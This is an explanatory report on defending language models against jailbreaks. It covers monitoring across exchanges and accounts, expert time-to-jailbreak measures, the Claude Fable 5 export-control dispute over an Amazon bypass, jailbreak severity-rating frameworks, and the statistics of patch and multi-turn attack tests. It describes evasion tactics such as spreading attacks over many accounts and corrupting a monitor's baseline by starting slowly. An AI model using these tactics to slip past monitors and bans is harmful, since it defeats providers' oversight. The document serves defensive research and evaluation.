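In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated attack got past both Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers for a few hundred dollars each. However, the attack needed hundreds of thousands of queries and triggered the classifiers many times.

AISI doubts that better classifiers alone can stop such attacks, since each one judges a single exchange. It recommends adding batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many exchanges. If a visitor asks the museum's chatbot for the hiding place in 400 slightly different ways, each refusal may be correct, but a staff member who read all 400 messages would know that the visitor was searching for a jailbreak. The museum could then block the visitor before the search succeeded.

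Account bans can make a cheap search expensive. Suppose an attacker sends $q$ queries at a price of $c$ each and $f$ of them set off a classifier. If the provider closes an account after $b$ flags and a new account costs $a$, the total cost is roughly

$$\text{cost} = qc + \frac{f}{b}\,a$$

As a hypothetical example, if a search triggered 300,000 flags and each account lasted for 100, the attacker would use up 3,000 accounts. At $5 each, they would add $15,000 to a bill of a few hundred dollars. AISI's testers avoided this cost because their accounts were exempt from bans. On standard accounts, repeated flags would probably have ended or at least slowed the attack.

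Attackers can try to avoid a ban by using many accounts from the start, each sending too few suspicious messages to stand out, so the provider has to connect the accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) tested a monitor that keeps a record of related activity across accounts, using simulated cyberattacks hidden in a hundred times as much harmless traffic. It caught 65.8% of the attacks, while the best ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same false-alarm rate of 1.47%. It also caught attacks earlier, and did much better with only ten times as much harmless traffic.

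That is a useful gain, but the false alarms would make automatic bans risky. With a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, the monitor would wrongly flag about 2.2 harmless conversations for every harmful one it caught. The ratio would be far worse on a public service, where harmful conversations are probably much rarer. A provider would need people, or a second, more careful check, to decide which accounts to close.

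Research on a related problem suggests that coordinated attackers can be harder to detect on services with more accounts. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) studies groups of accounts that work together to copy a model by collecting its replies. With 50 colluding accounts among 1,000, the paper reports three weekly detection rates between 75% and 100%. With 50 among 10,000, two of those rates fell to 0% and 3%, while the third stayed at 100%. Large services have many more than 10,000 accounts, but a well-chosen detection method may still work at that scale.

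The paper also warns that ordinary users can look coordinated. If a school class visits the museum, thirty children may ask the chatbot the same question within minutes. A provider therefore has to measure normal coordination before it can detect coordinated attacks. An attacker who starts slowly during this period can corrupt the measurement, which sharply reduced detection in the paper's tests. If attackers imitate ordinary users but still differ from them in some way, a provider that adds up the evidence over several weeks will still detect them, only later.

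Adding up evidence of an attack works only if the attack leaves some. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes a search that leaves a lot of evidence, but a finished jailbreak can leave little. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a monitor that tracked the apparent harmfulness of a conversation from turn to turn raised an alarm in only 12.1% of the 2,526 conversations that ended in a jailbreak. It raised one in 15.1% of the others, some of which may have been failed attacks, so an alarm would have been no reason to suspect that a jailbreak had succeeded.

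Providers therefore have their best chance of catching an attacker who is still searching for a jailbreak. Someone who buys a working jailbreak, or copies one from a public forum, can skip the search. Bans will work best against people who have to find their own jailbreaks, and will do little to stop people who buy one unless the provider also patches the flaw.

### How long experts need

AISI has tested leading developers' safeguards for several years, and measures their strength by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. The rise Davies reported, from 10 minutes to over 7 hours, comes from comparing two models. The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls the change "a roughly 40-fold improvement".

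According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. For the first model, the testers used an attack that was already public, but they had to invent one for the second, so the two times measure somewhat different work. Anyone who got the new jailbreak before the developer patched it would need only minutes instead of the 7 hours.

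Two models are too few to establish a trend for the whole industry, and the rest of AISI's results are uneven. On one model, a jailbreak took about 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. Davies says this unevenness is partly why public reports seem to conflict. A system card, the safety report a developer publishes with a new model, may show strong results for biology while users post easy jailbreaks for other subjects.

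Davies acknowledges that the measure is rough. His team has become more skilled, so the times may understate how much the safeguards have improved. The times also reflect specialists' skill, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer than 7 hours for the same task. Its newer automated attack took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help.

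Greater general ability explains little of the progress. In a comparison of models attacked in a public competition, scores on a science exam accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Davies attributes the progress mainly to deliberate investment, such as separate classifiers and additional training. If he is right, developers can't expect jailbreaks to disappear as models become more capable, but any developer willing to spend the money can make jailbreaks much harder to find.

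### Is raising the cost enough?

The evidence so far gives some support to the view that defence is an endless cycle. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. Davies expects attacks to become more complex as defences improve, and thinks developers are "a long way from cracking it". A defence that attackers can break with a day's work on rented computers isn't secure by the standard that Nasr and colleagues borrow from computer security.

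That standard leaves out how many people will do the day's work. Nasr and colleagues themselves consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. The only high-risk flaw in Anthropic's final version took 30 hours to find, and most people who try a jailbreak from a forum will not spend that long looking for another one. An attack that works every time for an expert can still be too difficult for nearly everyone who might misuse the model.

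How long a jailbreak lasts matters as much as how long it takes to find. A criminal who needs a model's help every day to write fraudulent messages gets little from a jailbreak that took 30 hours to find and stops working a day later. Sangfor already patches new threats within about a day of staff noticing them. The provider only has to keep finding and closing jailbreaks faster than the criminal can profitably replace them. Someone who uses a jailbreak rarely and quietly may keep it much longer, because the provider has to notice it before patching it.

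For the most serious dangers, how well a patched system protects depends on how many answers an attacker needs. A novice who needs reliable help with dozens of steps has to keep a jailbreak working throughout, and each request gives the provider another chance to notice. A trained scientist who lacks one piece of information may need the jailbreak to work only once, so the only protection is the difficulty of getting it to work the first time.

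An attacker can also choose a less protected model. FAR.AI found cheap universal jailbreaks for two of the four flagship models it tested, so hardening the other two does little to stop someone who can get equally good help from these. Models with public weights are a larger problem, since anyone running one can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't patch copies already downloaded.

AISI argues that strong safeguards create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a dangerous capability but few malicious people can use it. Governments and companies can use the time to prepare, for example by fixing software that a new model could help criminals attack. AISI cites estimates that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones in 2025. If that gap still holds, even excellent safeguards on closed models may delay the spread of a capability by less than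 a year, unless developers of open models find a way to leave it out. Making jailbreaks harder and patching them quickly may be enough against fraud and other crimes that depend on constant use of a model, but delaying access to a weapon that could kill thousands is valuable only if someone uses the time to prepare.

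## Which jailbreaks need fixing first?

If skilled attackers will always find some way past a model's safeguards, its developer has to decide which jailbreaks to fix first. Counting them doesn't help much, because some do more harm than others. Suppose children find twelve ways to make the museum's chatbot reveal a clue that is already on a poster in the entrance hall, and one way to make it reveal every treasure hunt hiding place for the rest of the year. Fixing the first twelve would cut the count from thirteen to one, but children could still learn every hiding place.

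Attack success rates have the same limitation. They measure how often the model answers, but not how much the answer adds to what an attacker could already do. A jailbreak that works once in fifty tries may matter more than one that always works, if the first produces help that no other source offers and the second produces only what a search engine would. Counts of universal jailbreaks, such as the 448 that FAR.AI found for Grok 4.5, account for breadth but still leave out what the attacker gains.

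In June 2026, two of the world's most capable models went offline for nearly three weeks because of a disagreement about how serious one jailbreak was.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers meant to block dangerous help with hacking. A jailbreak that defeated all of Fable 5's safeguards would therefore give anyone who used it something close to Mythos 5.

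Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon told the administration about this on the evening of 11 June and that at least five other companies also called officials. The next day, officials spent hours trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.

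Later on 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model without a licence. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. The department let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

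The official reason, given in Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, was a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models (Reuters, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government thought the jailbreak gave Fable 5 the capabilities of Mythos. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

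Some officials also thought Anthropic had responded badly. A source familiar with their thinking told Axios that the company had dismissed the problem as isolated when it should have fixed it or paused access. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, defended the order before Congress in July, saying it was based on an evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026).

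Anthropic replied that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and found that many less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also identify them. Every model it tried, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstrated. Anthropic also said that its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin", and that Amazon had only got into this margin.

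Some outside experts agreed. Anthropic had shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

Anthropic's tests are good evidence about what the bypass had already done. If a model that anyone can download finds the same flaws, withdrawing Fable 5 did not keep those flaws from attackers. The government also had to worry about what the bypass might do next. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but its published comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so it can't show what else the bypass could do. A better test would have used the same technique to ask Fable 5 for vulnerabilities that Mythos 5 can find and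 weaker models can't.

The government's case is harder to check because the government has explained less. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick's letter did not identify the military intelligence uses the models made possible. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards in place before and after the incident and agreed that both sets were extremely strong. That assessment is hard to reconcile with an emergency, although strong safeguards can still have one serious gap.

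The lifting of the controls doesn't show who was right either, because Anthropic had changed the safeguards in the meantime, training a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* adds that, according to Lutnick, the company agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

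The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. If Anthropic is right about the bypass, programmers are getting more refusals because the classifier is blocking something that attackers can easily get elsewhere. Fixing a minor jailbreak urgently can do more harm than leaving it alone for a while.

### Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of an agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. In July, it published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale covers jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks and has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical).

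The level depends on four scores:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is how many different targets and tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, and one that takes months of specialist work gets 0.

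A rater adds up the scores to get an initial level. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it, so adding points amounts to multiplying the underlying quantities. This makes sense if risk is roughly the damage an attack could do times the chance that someone carries it out. But a jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's abilities shouldn't be rated serious just because it is easy to use, and addition alone can't prevent that. Under the draft, the rater therefore stops scoring and assigns CJS-0 if the capability gain is 0.

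Success rates still somewhat affect the result. A technique that needs many retries scores lower for ease of weaponisation. It also scores lower for capability gain if only some of its outputs work and only an expert can tell which.

Raters may raise the initial level but not lower it. They might raise it if the developer has no quick fix, if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with others, or if a single output is severe enough, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software. The last exception is needed because a technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0 for breadth, however much damage that vulnerability could cause.

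AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* likewise warns that limited jailbreaks in high-risk domains are still dangerous, although it treats universal ones as the greatest concern. It reports that a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two systems on which FAR.AI's search had found no universal jailbreaks.

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass would have a capability gain of 0 and be rated CJS-0. If it gave access to Mythos-level capabilities, as the government believed, the gain would be near the maximum. Using the scale would have focused the dispute on how much capability the bypass added, which both sides could test, though it would not have ended the dispute.

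### The Jailbreak Rating Framework

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released Version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. The Forum's members include OpenAI, which Techzine had noted was missing from the list of partners behind Anthropic's draft. The framework closely resembles that draft, but raters score each of its four dimensions from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware describes the two ends of each scale roughly as follows.

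| Dimension | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | Similar to the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyber misuse without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to steer the model | Lets a novice carry out an automated task with little effort |
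| Ease of discovery | Takes a lot of money, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up and use it |

Capability gain and scope measure severity, and the other two dimensions measure likelihood. The final rating, from low to critical, comes from adding the two together:

$$\text{total} = \underbrace{\text{gain}+\text{scope}}_{\text{severity}} + \underbrace{\text{deployment}+\text{discovery}}_{\text{likelihood}}$$

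Capability gain also sets a minimum and a maximum for the other scores, so a jailbreak that offers attackers nothing new can't get a high rating through them.

Two invented jailbreaks differ in how easy they are to obtain and in what they let an attacker do. The forum trick is a sentence that anyone can copy from a public website. It gets a model to run the same website checks as a free security scanner and to write a prank program like those anyone can download. The laboratory jailbreak took specialists months and a large computing budget to find. With it, a model guided throughout by an expert will find unknown software flaws and write malware as well as it could without safeguards.

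| Dimension | Forum trick | Laboratory jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 3 |
| Capability scope | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | 3 | 0 |
| Ease of discovery | 3 | 0 |
| Total out of 12 | 9 | 6 |

If the scores were simply added, the forum trick would rank as more urgent than the laboratory jailbreak. The ceiling prevents this by keeping the forum trick at the bottom of the scale, where the developer would handle it under its usual policies. The floor should keep the laboratory jailbreak from getting a low rating merely because it is hard to find and use. Its exact rating would depend on where the Forum sets the boundaries between bands.

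An older formula shows what happens when a score leaves out capability gain. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* rates jailbreaks from 0 to 10 using the share of vendors affected ($V$), the share of models affected ($M$), the share of subjects the technique works on ($R$) and the quality of the output ($F$):

$$\text{score} = 10\,(0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F)$$

0DIN's example is a jailbreak that affects three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with an output quality of 80%. It scores 6.95. A trick that made every model answer on every subject would score the maximum of 10, even if all the answers were in a public library. The formula is useful for measuring how widely a weakness has spread, but a developer who used it to set priorities could fix the forum trick first.

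The Forum invited comments on its framework until 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on it in the meantime. Kumari reports in *AI jailbreak* that the Forum also plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks.

### A baseline that moves

Capability gain is the most important score in both frameworks, and it depends on what else is available to attackers at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it just before then would have been serious, but today it would rate CJS-0 because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

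Ratings can also rise. Suppose the developer leaves the forum trick unfixed, and its next model can find flaws that no other tool can. If the same sentence still works and gives full access to the new ability, the capability gain score rises from 0 to 3 and the total from 9 to 12. If someone posts the laboratory jailbreak online, its ease-of-discovery score rises from 0 to 3. A developer therefore has to re-rate its unfixed jailbreaks before each new release and whenever one becomes public.

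It is also unclear which alternatives the baseline should include. In an example about knocking websites offline, Tom's Hardware counts both black-market services and language models with fewer safeguards. Including those models makes sense, since attackers can switch to them, but it also means that one company's weak safeguards lower the ratings of jailbreaks in every other company's models. If several equally capable models had the same weakness, each developer could point to the others and rate the jailbreak of its own model 0.

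Small steps can add up in a similar way. If each year's models are slightly better at hacking than the last, and attackers can already jailbreak the older ones, each new jailbreak will seem to add little. After five years, attackers might be able to do far more, even though no single jailbreak received a high rating. One way to notice this would be to also compare each jailbreak against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2026.

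A jailbreak can fit both ends of the capability-gain scale. If it removes every safeguard from a mediocre model, it fits the description of a 3, but if that model is no better than existing tools, it also fits the description of a 0. The framework emphasizes what attackers gain, which suggests that the score should be 0. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) had already called the choice of baseline an open question, and the new framework doesn't fully resolve it.

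### Who does the rating

A developer that rates jailbreaks of its own models has an interest in low scores. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) argues that a scale owned by the companies it applies to will have the same credibility problem as software vendors scoring their own flaws. It favours having an independent body run the scale, ideally OWASP, a security organisation with a rival scoring project. The essay's writer is a founding member of that project, but the argument doesn't depend on that membership.

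Anthropic's rule against lowering the initial level only partly solves the problem, because the company can still choose low scores at the start. An outside rater would need the jailbreak itself, access to the model and a way to test weaker models on the same tasks. In the Fable 5 dispute, even Moussouris depended on Anthropic for a copy of the report. CAISI could rate jailbreaks for models released in the United States, though the government was also a party to that dispute.

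Even with independent ratings, developers would need more information to decide what to fix first. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which inspired both frameworks, has rated software flaws from 0 to 10 for about two decades. Resilient Cyber cites research in which choosing flaws to fix by severity score alone was no better than choosing at random. CVSS scores don't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw, and the US government has stopped using them to set repair deadlines for its agencies. Similarly, a developer should fix a medium-rated jailbreak that criminals are using every day before a high-rated one that only a trusted researcher knows.

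The right order also depends on how the model is used. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an assistant that can change a company's servers than in one that answers questions about deliveries. According to Kumari, Microsoft recommends judging an incident by its consequences, such as whether someone gained unauthorized access, and not by the technique alone. The model's developer often can't know those consequences, so each company that builds on the model has to work out its own priorities. Resilient Cyber expects most won't, because most never did so with CVSS.

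### Only cyber misuse

Neither framework covers chemical or biological weapons, and extending them would require another way to measure capability gain. Anthropic could measure the gain from the Amazon bypass by giving the same software to weaker models and checking whether they found the same flaws, but nobody can safely run a comparable test for a biological weapon. Raters would have to rely on experts' opinions of how useful an answer is, or on harmless substitute tasks in a laboratory.

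Scope would also need to be scored differently for biological weapons. An attacker can do only so much with a jailbreak that works for one kind of cyberattack. But a jailbreak that reveals only the last fact a trained scientist needs to make a biological weapon could be enough to make one, even though it would score 0 for scope.

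## How should tests of patches and of multi-turn attacks be designed?

After a developer patches the jailbreaks it chose to fix first, resending them would show very little about whether the patch works. Most studies of multi-turn attacks have a similar problem. They change the number of messages along with the number of turns, so they don't isolate the effect of turns. One experiment for patches and one for turns would close these gaps, but none of the studies described so far has run either in full.

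Both experiments start with a threat model, which Chouldechova and colleagues divide into the criteria for success, the range of goals an attacker might have, and conditions such as access, resources and information. The museum might count an attack as successful whenever the chatbot names a hiding place, draw its questions from the ones children ask about this year's hunt, and give each tester ten minutes. If it then gives testers an hour in the test after the patch, the success rates before and after no longer estimate the same thing.

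### Testing a patch on families it has not seen

The tester first sorts known jailbreaks into families, then splits the families at random. With twelve families, the developer might get examples from eight to build the patch, while the tester keeps the other four secret. The harmful requests need splitting too, or the patch could succeed by recognising the requests. Jailbreaks that share a main trick have to go in the same family, or a family the tester kept secret might not be new to the developer. FAR.AI's measure of overlap between jailbreaks could help check this.

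The patched system then faces four sets of inputs, shown here for a museum that has patched its chatbot against Pig Latin.

| Test set | Example | What the tester learns |
|---|---|---|
| Same family, new requests | A Pig Latin question about a different hiding place | Whether the patch covers more than the messages already seen |
| New variant of the family | The same question in another language game | Whether it covers the strategy or only its surface |
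| Families left out | A child who claims to be the museum's director | Whether it works across families |
| Matched harmless requests | A Pig Latin question about the toilets | Whether it blocks the disguise itself |

*Rapid Response* included the first two sets but left out no families, and its harmless prompts rarely resembled the attacks. With twelve families, the developer can build three patches by the same method, each leaving out a different four, so that every family is tested once as a new one. This takes three times as much work, but the result depends less on which families the tester leaves out.

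The tester also has to rerun the attacks on the unpatched system, because researchers usually start from attacks that have already succeeded, some of them by luck. Suppose 100 attacks each work half the time, and the tester tries each one once and keeps the 50 or so that succeed. If the tester sends those 50 again, only about 25 will work, even if the system hasn't changed. A patch that did nothing would therefore seem to have halved the success rate. To avoid this error, the tester can send every selected attack again to both versions, in random order.

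The next test uses attackers who adapt and who know how the finished patch works. The tester randomly assigns each attacker to either the patched or the unpatched version, but not both, because practice on one would help them attack the other. Every attacker gets the same budget, and the most useful result is how much of it they need before their first success. If the typical time rises from two hours to twenty, the patch has made a large difference, but a test that recorded only whether anyone succeeded would show none. The tester counts attackers who run out of time as needing at least that long, because dropping them would make the patch look weaker than it is.

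A test's result also depends on how hard the attackers try. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) recommends hiring contractors with proven skill, paying them a bonus for success and replacing those who do much worse than the rest. They should not own shares in the developer, because they would gain from a release that their success might delay. They should also have whatever a real attacker could get, including other AI models and jailbreaks sold online.

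Finally, the tester measures over-refusal both with and without the patch, since the unpatched version may already refuse some harmless requests. The test needs a harmless request to match each harmful one, on a similar subject and in the same disguise, as well as a sample of ordinary traffic. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that companies publish false-positive rates on harmless prompts along with their safeguards' performance on shared benchmarks.

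### Separating turns from attempts

The multi-turn experiment combines each number of turns with each number of attempts. Every condition uses the same attacker, requests and judge. The success rates in this table are invented.

| | One attempt | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| **One turn per attempt** | 20% (1 message) | 45% (5 messages) |
| **Five turns per attempt** | 55% (5 messages) | 80% (25 messages) |

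Many published studies compare the 55% for a conversation with the 20% for a single message and attribute the 35-point difference to conversation. But five messages in separate windows already reach 45%, so 25 of those points could come from repeated attempts, and conversation adds only 10. The 80% should be compared with the success rate of 25 single messages in 25 separate windows. If that rate were 78%, an attacker willing to send 25 messages would gain almost nothing from conversation.

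The attacker must also have the same information in both formats. Mia can read each refusal before she opens a new window, so an attacker model that sends separate prompts should see all its earlier messages and the replies to them. The formats then differ only in whether the target sees them too. Otherwise, the experiment couldn't separate the target's response to the conversation from the attacker's ability to learn from it.

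Tom's sixth message may make no sense alone. If he writes "So is it behind that one?", a chatbot in a new window can't answer. The experiment therefore needs two versions. In the first, the tester sends the same message with and without the earlier conversation. This isolates the effect of the history but puts messages that refer back to it at a disadvantage. In the second, the attacker writes a message that can stand alone whenever it opens a new window. If history helps in the first version, but attacks in the second succeed equally often in one conversation and in new windows, then conversation weakens the safeguards but attackers can do just as well without it.

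In another condition, testers could send the whole conversation as one message, as *M2S* does, to check whether sending it in stages matters.

To keep budgets equal, a test must count refused messages even when a multi-turn attack withdraws and replaces them. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting the limit on replies, the number of separate searches and the stopping rule. They also recommend counting the calls that build an attack separately from those that reach the target. The baseline is the unchanged request, sent once and also five times.

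The judge should grade the same number of replies in each condition, or its false positives will favour the condition with more replies. It should also see all five replies together, since an attacker may collect an answer in pieces, whether from one conversation or from five. Human graders should not know which format produced the replies. Nguyen and colleagues also distinguish the judge used to guide an attack from the judge used to score the final result. An attacker that keeps whatever the guiding judge scores highly will accumulate that judge's mistakes, and the same judge would then count them as successes.

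### How many requests are enough?

A success rate from a small test can be far from the truth. If an attack succeeds on 10 of 50 requests, the rate is 20%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 33%. This is the Wilson interval. For an observed rate $\hat p$ on $n$ requests, with $z = 1.96$, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

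The simpler textbook interval, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives a similar range, 9% to 31%, but it is unreliable when successes are rare. If none of the 50 attacks works, it runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the system is certain to be secure, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 7%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that the textbook method fails on small samples and recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chooses Wilson for yes-or-no results, after comparing methods on real and simulated data.

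Comparing two rates takes more requests than most people expect. By convention, researchers want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the size they care about. With different requests for the two versions of a system, the number needed for each is approximately

$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

For a patch that lowers the success rate from 20% to 10%, this gives 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 200 requests per version. With 50 per version, the test would miss the improvement about 70% of the time. Smaller effects need far larger tests. Gibbs and colleagues found a 3-point difference between single prompts and conversations. Reliably detecting a difference that small would take about 2,800 attacks in each format, and they had 382.

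Testing the same requests before and after the patch can reduce the number. Some requests are easy to jailbreak and others hard, and pairing removes much of this variation from the comparison. The usual test for paired yes-or-no results is McNemar's, which ignores every request that came out the same both times. If $b$ requests succeeded only before the patch and $c$ only after it, the test statistic is

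$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. Suppose the rate on 100 requests falls from 20% to 10% because 12 attacks stopped working and 2 started. The statistic is 100/14, or 7.1, which is good evidence that the patch helped. If the pattern of changes stays like this, about 110 requests are enough for 80% power, instead of 200 per version.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) shows that the power of this test rises with the number of items, the size of the difference and how often the two systems agree. How much pairing reduces the number of items needed therefore varies. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found a median reduction by a factor of 2.15 across 40 pairs of language models, with a range of 1.3 to 5.4. Those comparisons measured accuracy on a benchmark. Pairing may help less with jailbreaks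 if a target often answers a prompt once and refuses it the next time, because the results for many requests will then change by chance.

Sampling several replies to each request reduces that randomness, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a sample-size formula that accounts for the number of samples per question. However, more replies cannot make up for too few requests, because 200 results from ten replies to each of 20 requests still cover only 20 requests.

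For patches, the number of families matters even more. If a patch stops all four left-out families, and we treat them as a random sample, the Wilson interval for the share of new families it would stop runs from 51% to 100%, however many requests the tester used for each. If the tester rotated which families were left out and the patches stopped all twelve, the lower end would rise to 76%. Even that is optimistic, because the next family that attackers invent may be unlike any in a collection of old ones.

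Few researchers do these calculations. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025) examined papers from the previous three years that reported attack success rates and found that only about 5% had tested statistically whether the rates could vary by chance.

### Testing the patching process

A developer that patches continually also needs to test the patching process, including how much an attacker can get before each patch arrives. Clymer and colleagues describe how a hypothetical developer could do this in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a set level. A red team works through a list of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each member takes to get each additional answer. Every 24 hours, the developer retrains the model and its classifiers on any jailbreaks it has found.

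A 24-hour patch cycle gives a misleading result in a test like this. A novice trying to build a weapon asks a question, then spends hours or days acting on the answer, so they may use a universal jailbreak only a few times before the next patch removes it. A red-teamer, who has nothing to build, could get answers to all 60 requests on the list in an afternoon, which would make patching look useless.

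Clymer and colleagues trigger a patch after 24 hours or after a red-teamer has obtained a set number of harmful answers, whichever comes first. That number should be the most harmful answers a real attacker could use in a day. In their example, the red-teamer gets three answers from the new jailbreak, as a novice attacker would, and then faces a patched system.

The rule depends on experts' estimate of the daily limit. If attackers can save up answers for later, or have helpers who work on several steps at once, a limit of three is too low and the test will make the safeguards look stronger than they are. The developer should also patch only the attacks that its normal monitoring detects. During the test, it learns of every successful attack from the red team's submissions, but a real attacker's undetected success would not trigger a patch.

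When safeguards are strong, the red team may find only one jailbreak in months of work. The developer then sees its patching process respond only once, and that response may have been unusually good or bad. Clymer and colleagues propose oversampling the cases where a jailbreak is found. The developer edits the jailbreak into several variants and gives each to a different red-teamer. Each red-teamer's results show one way events might have gone, and averaging them reduces the effect of luck.

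The developer has to correct for the oversampling when it estimates the overall risk. Suppose red-teamers find a jailbreak in one of every 20 week-long sessions, and red-teamers who are given a variant get six harmful answers on average before patches stop them. The estimate is then 6/20, or 0.3 harmful answers per session. The variants also all come from one discovery, so testing ten of them gives good evidence of how the developer handles that jailbreak but little evidence of how it would handle an unrelated one.

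To turn these measurements into a decision, Clymer and colleagues estimate how much the safeguards slow an attacker down. If someone without safeguards in the way makes $Q$ requests a day, $r$ requests take $r/Q$ days. Let $E(r)$ be the extra days needed to get past the safeguards for all of them. The chance of success, $p$, is then the same as without safeguards but arrives later:

$$p_{\text{with}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right) = p_{\text{without}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

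For example, an attacker who needs 100 answers at five a day would take 20 days. If getting past the safeguards adds 40 days, the attacker needs 60 for the same chance of success, and many people would give up before then. The developer combines this delay with experts' estimates of how many people will try, how long they will persist and how much damage a success would do. The inputs are so uncertain that Clymer and colleagues call their version a toy model. It is still useful for comparing two patching schedules, because errors in the estimated number of attackers or the estimated damage affect both equally.

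### Reporting more than one success rate

Most attacks have settings, such as how many rounds of rewriting they allow, and researchers often publish the success rate for only one combination. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose publishing the rate for every combination tested, with two summary figures. The variant sensitivity measure (VSM) shows how far the best setting is from the average one:

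$$\mathrm{VSM} = \frac{\text{best ASR}-\text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}$$

A value of 0 means all settings work equally well, and a value near 1 means the best one works far better than the others. Union coverage is the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeded.

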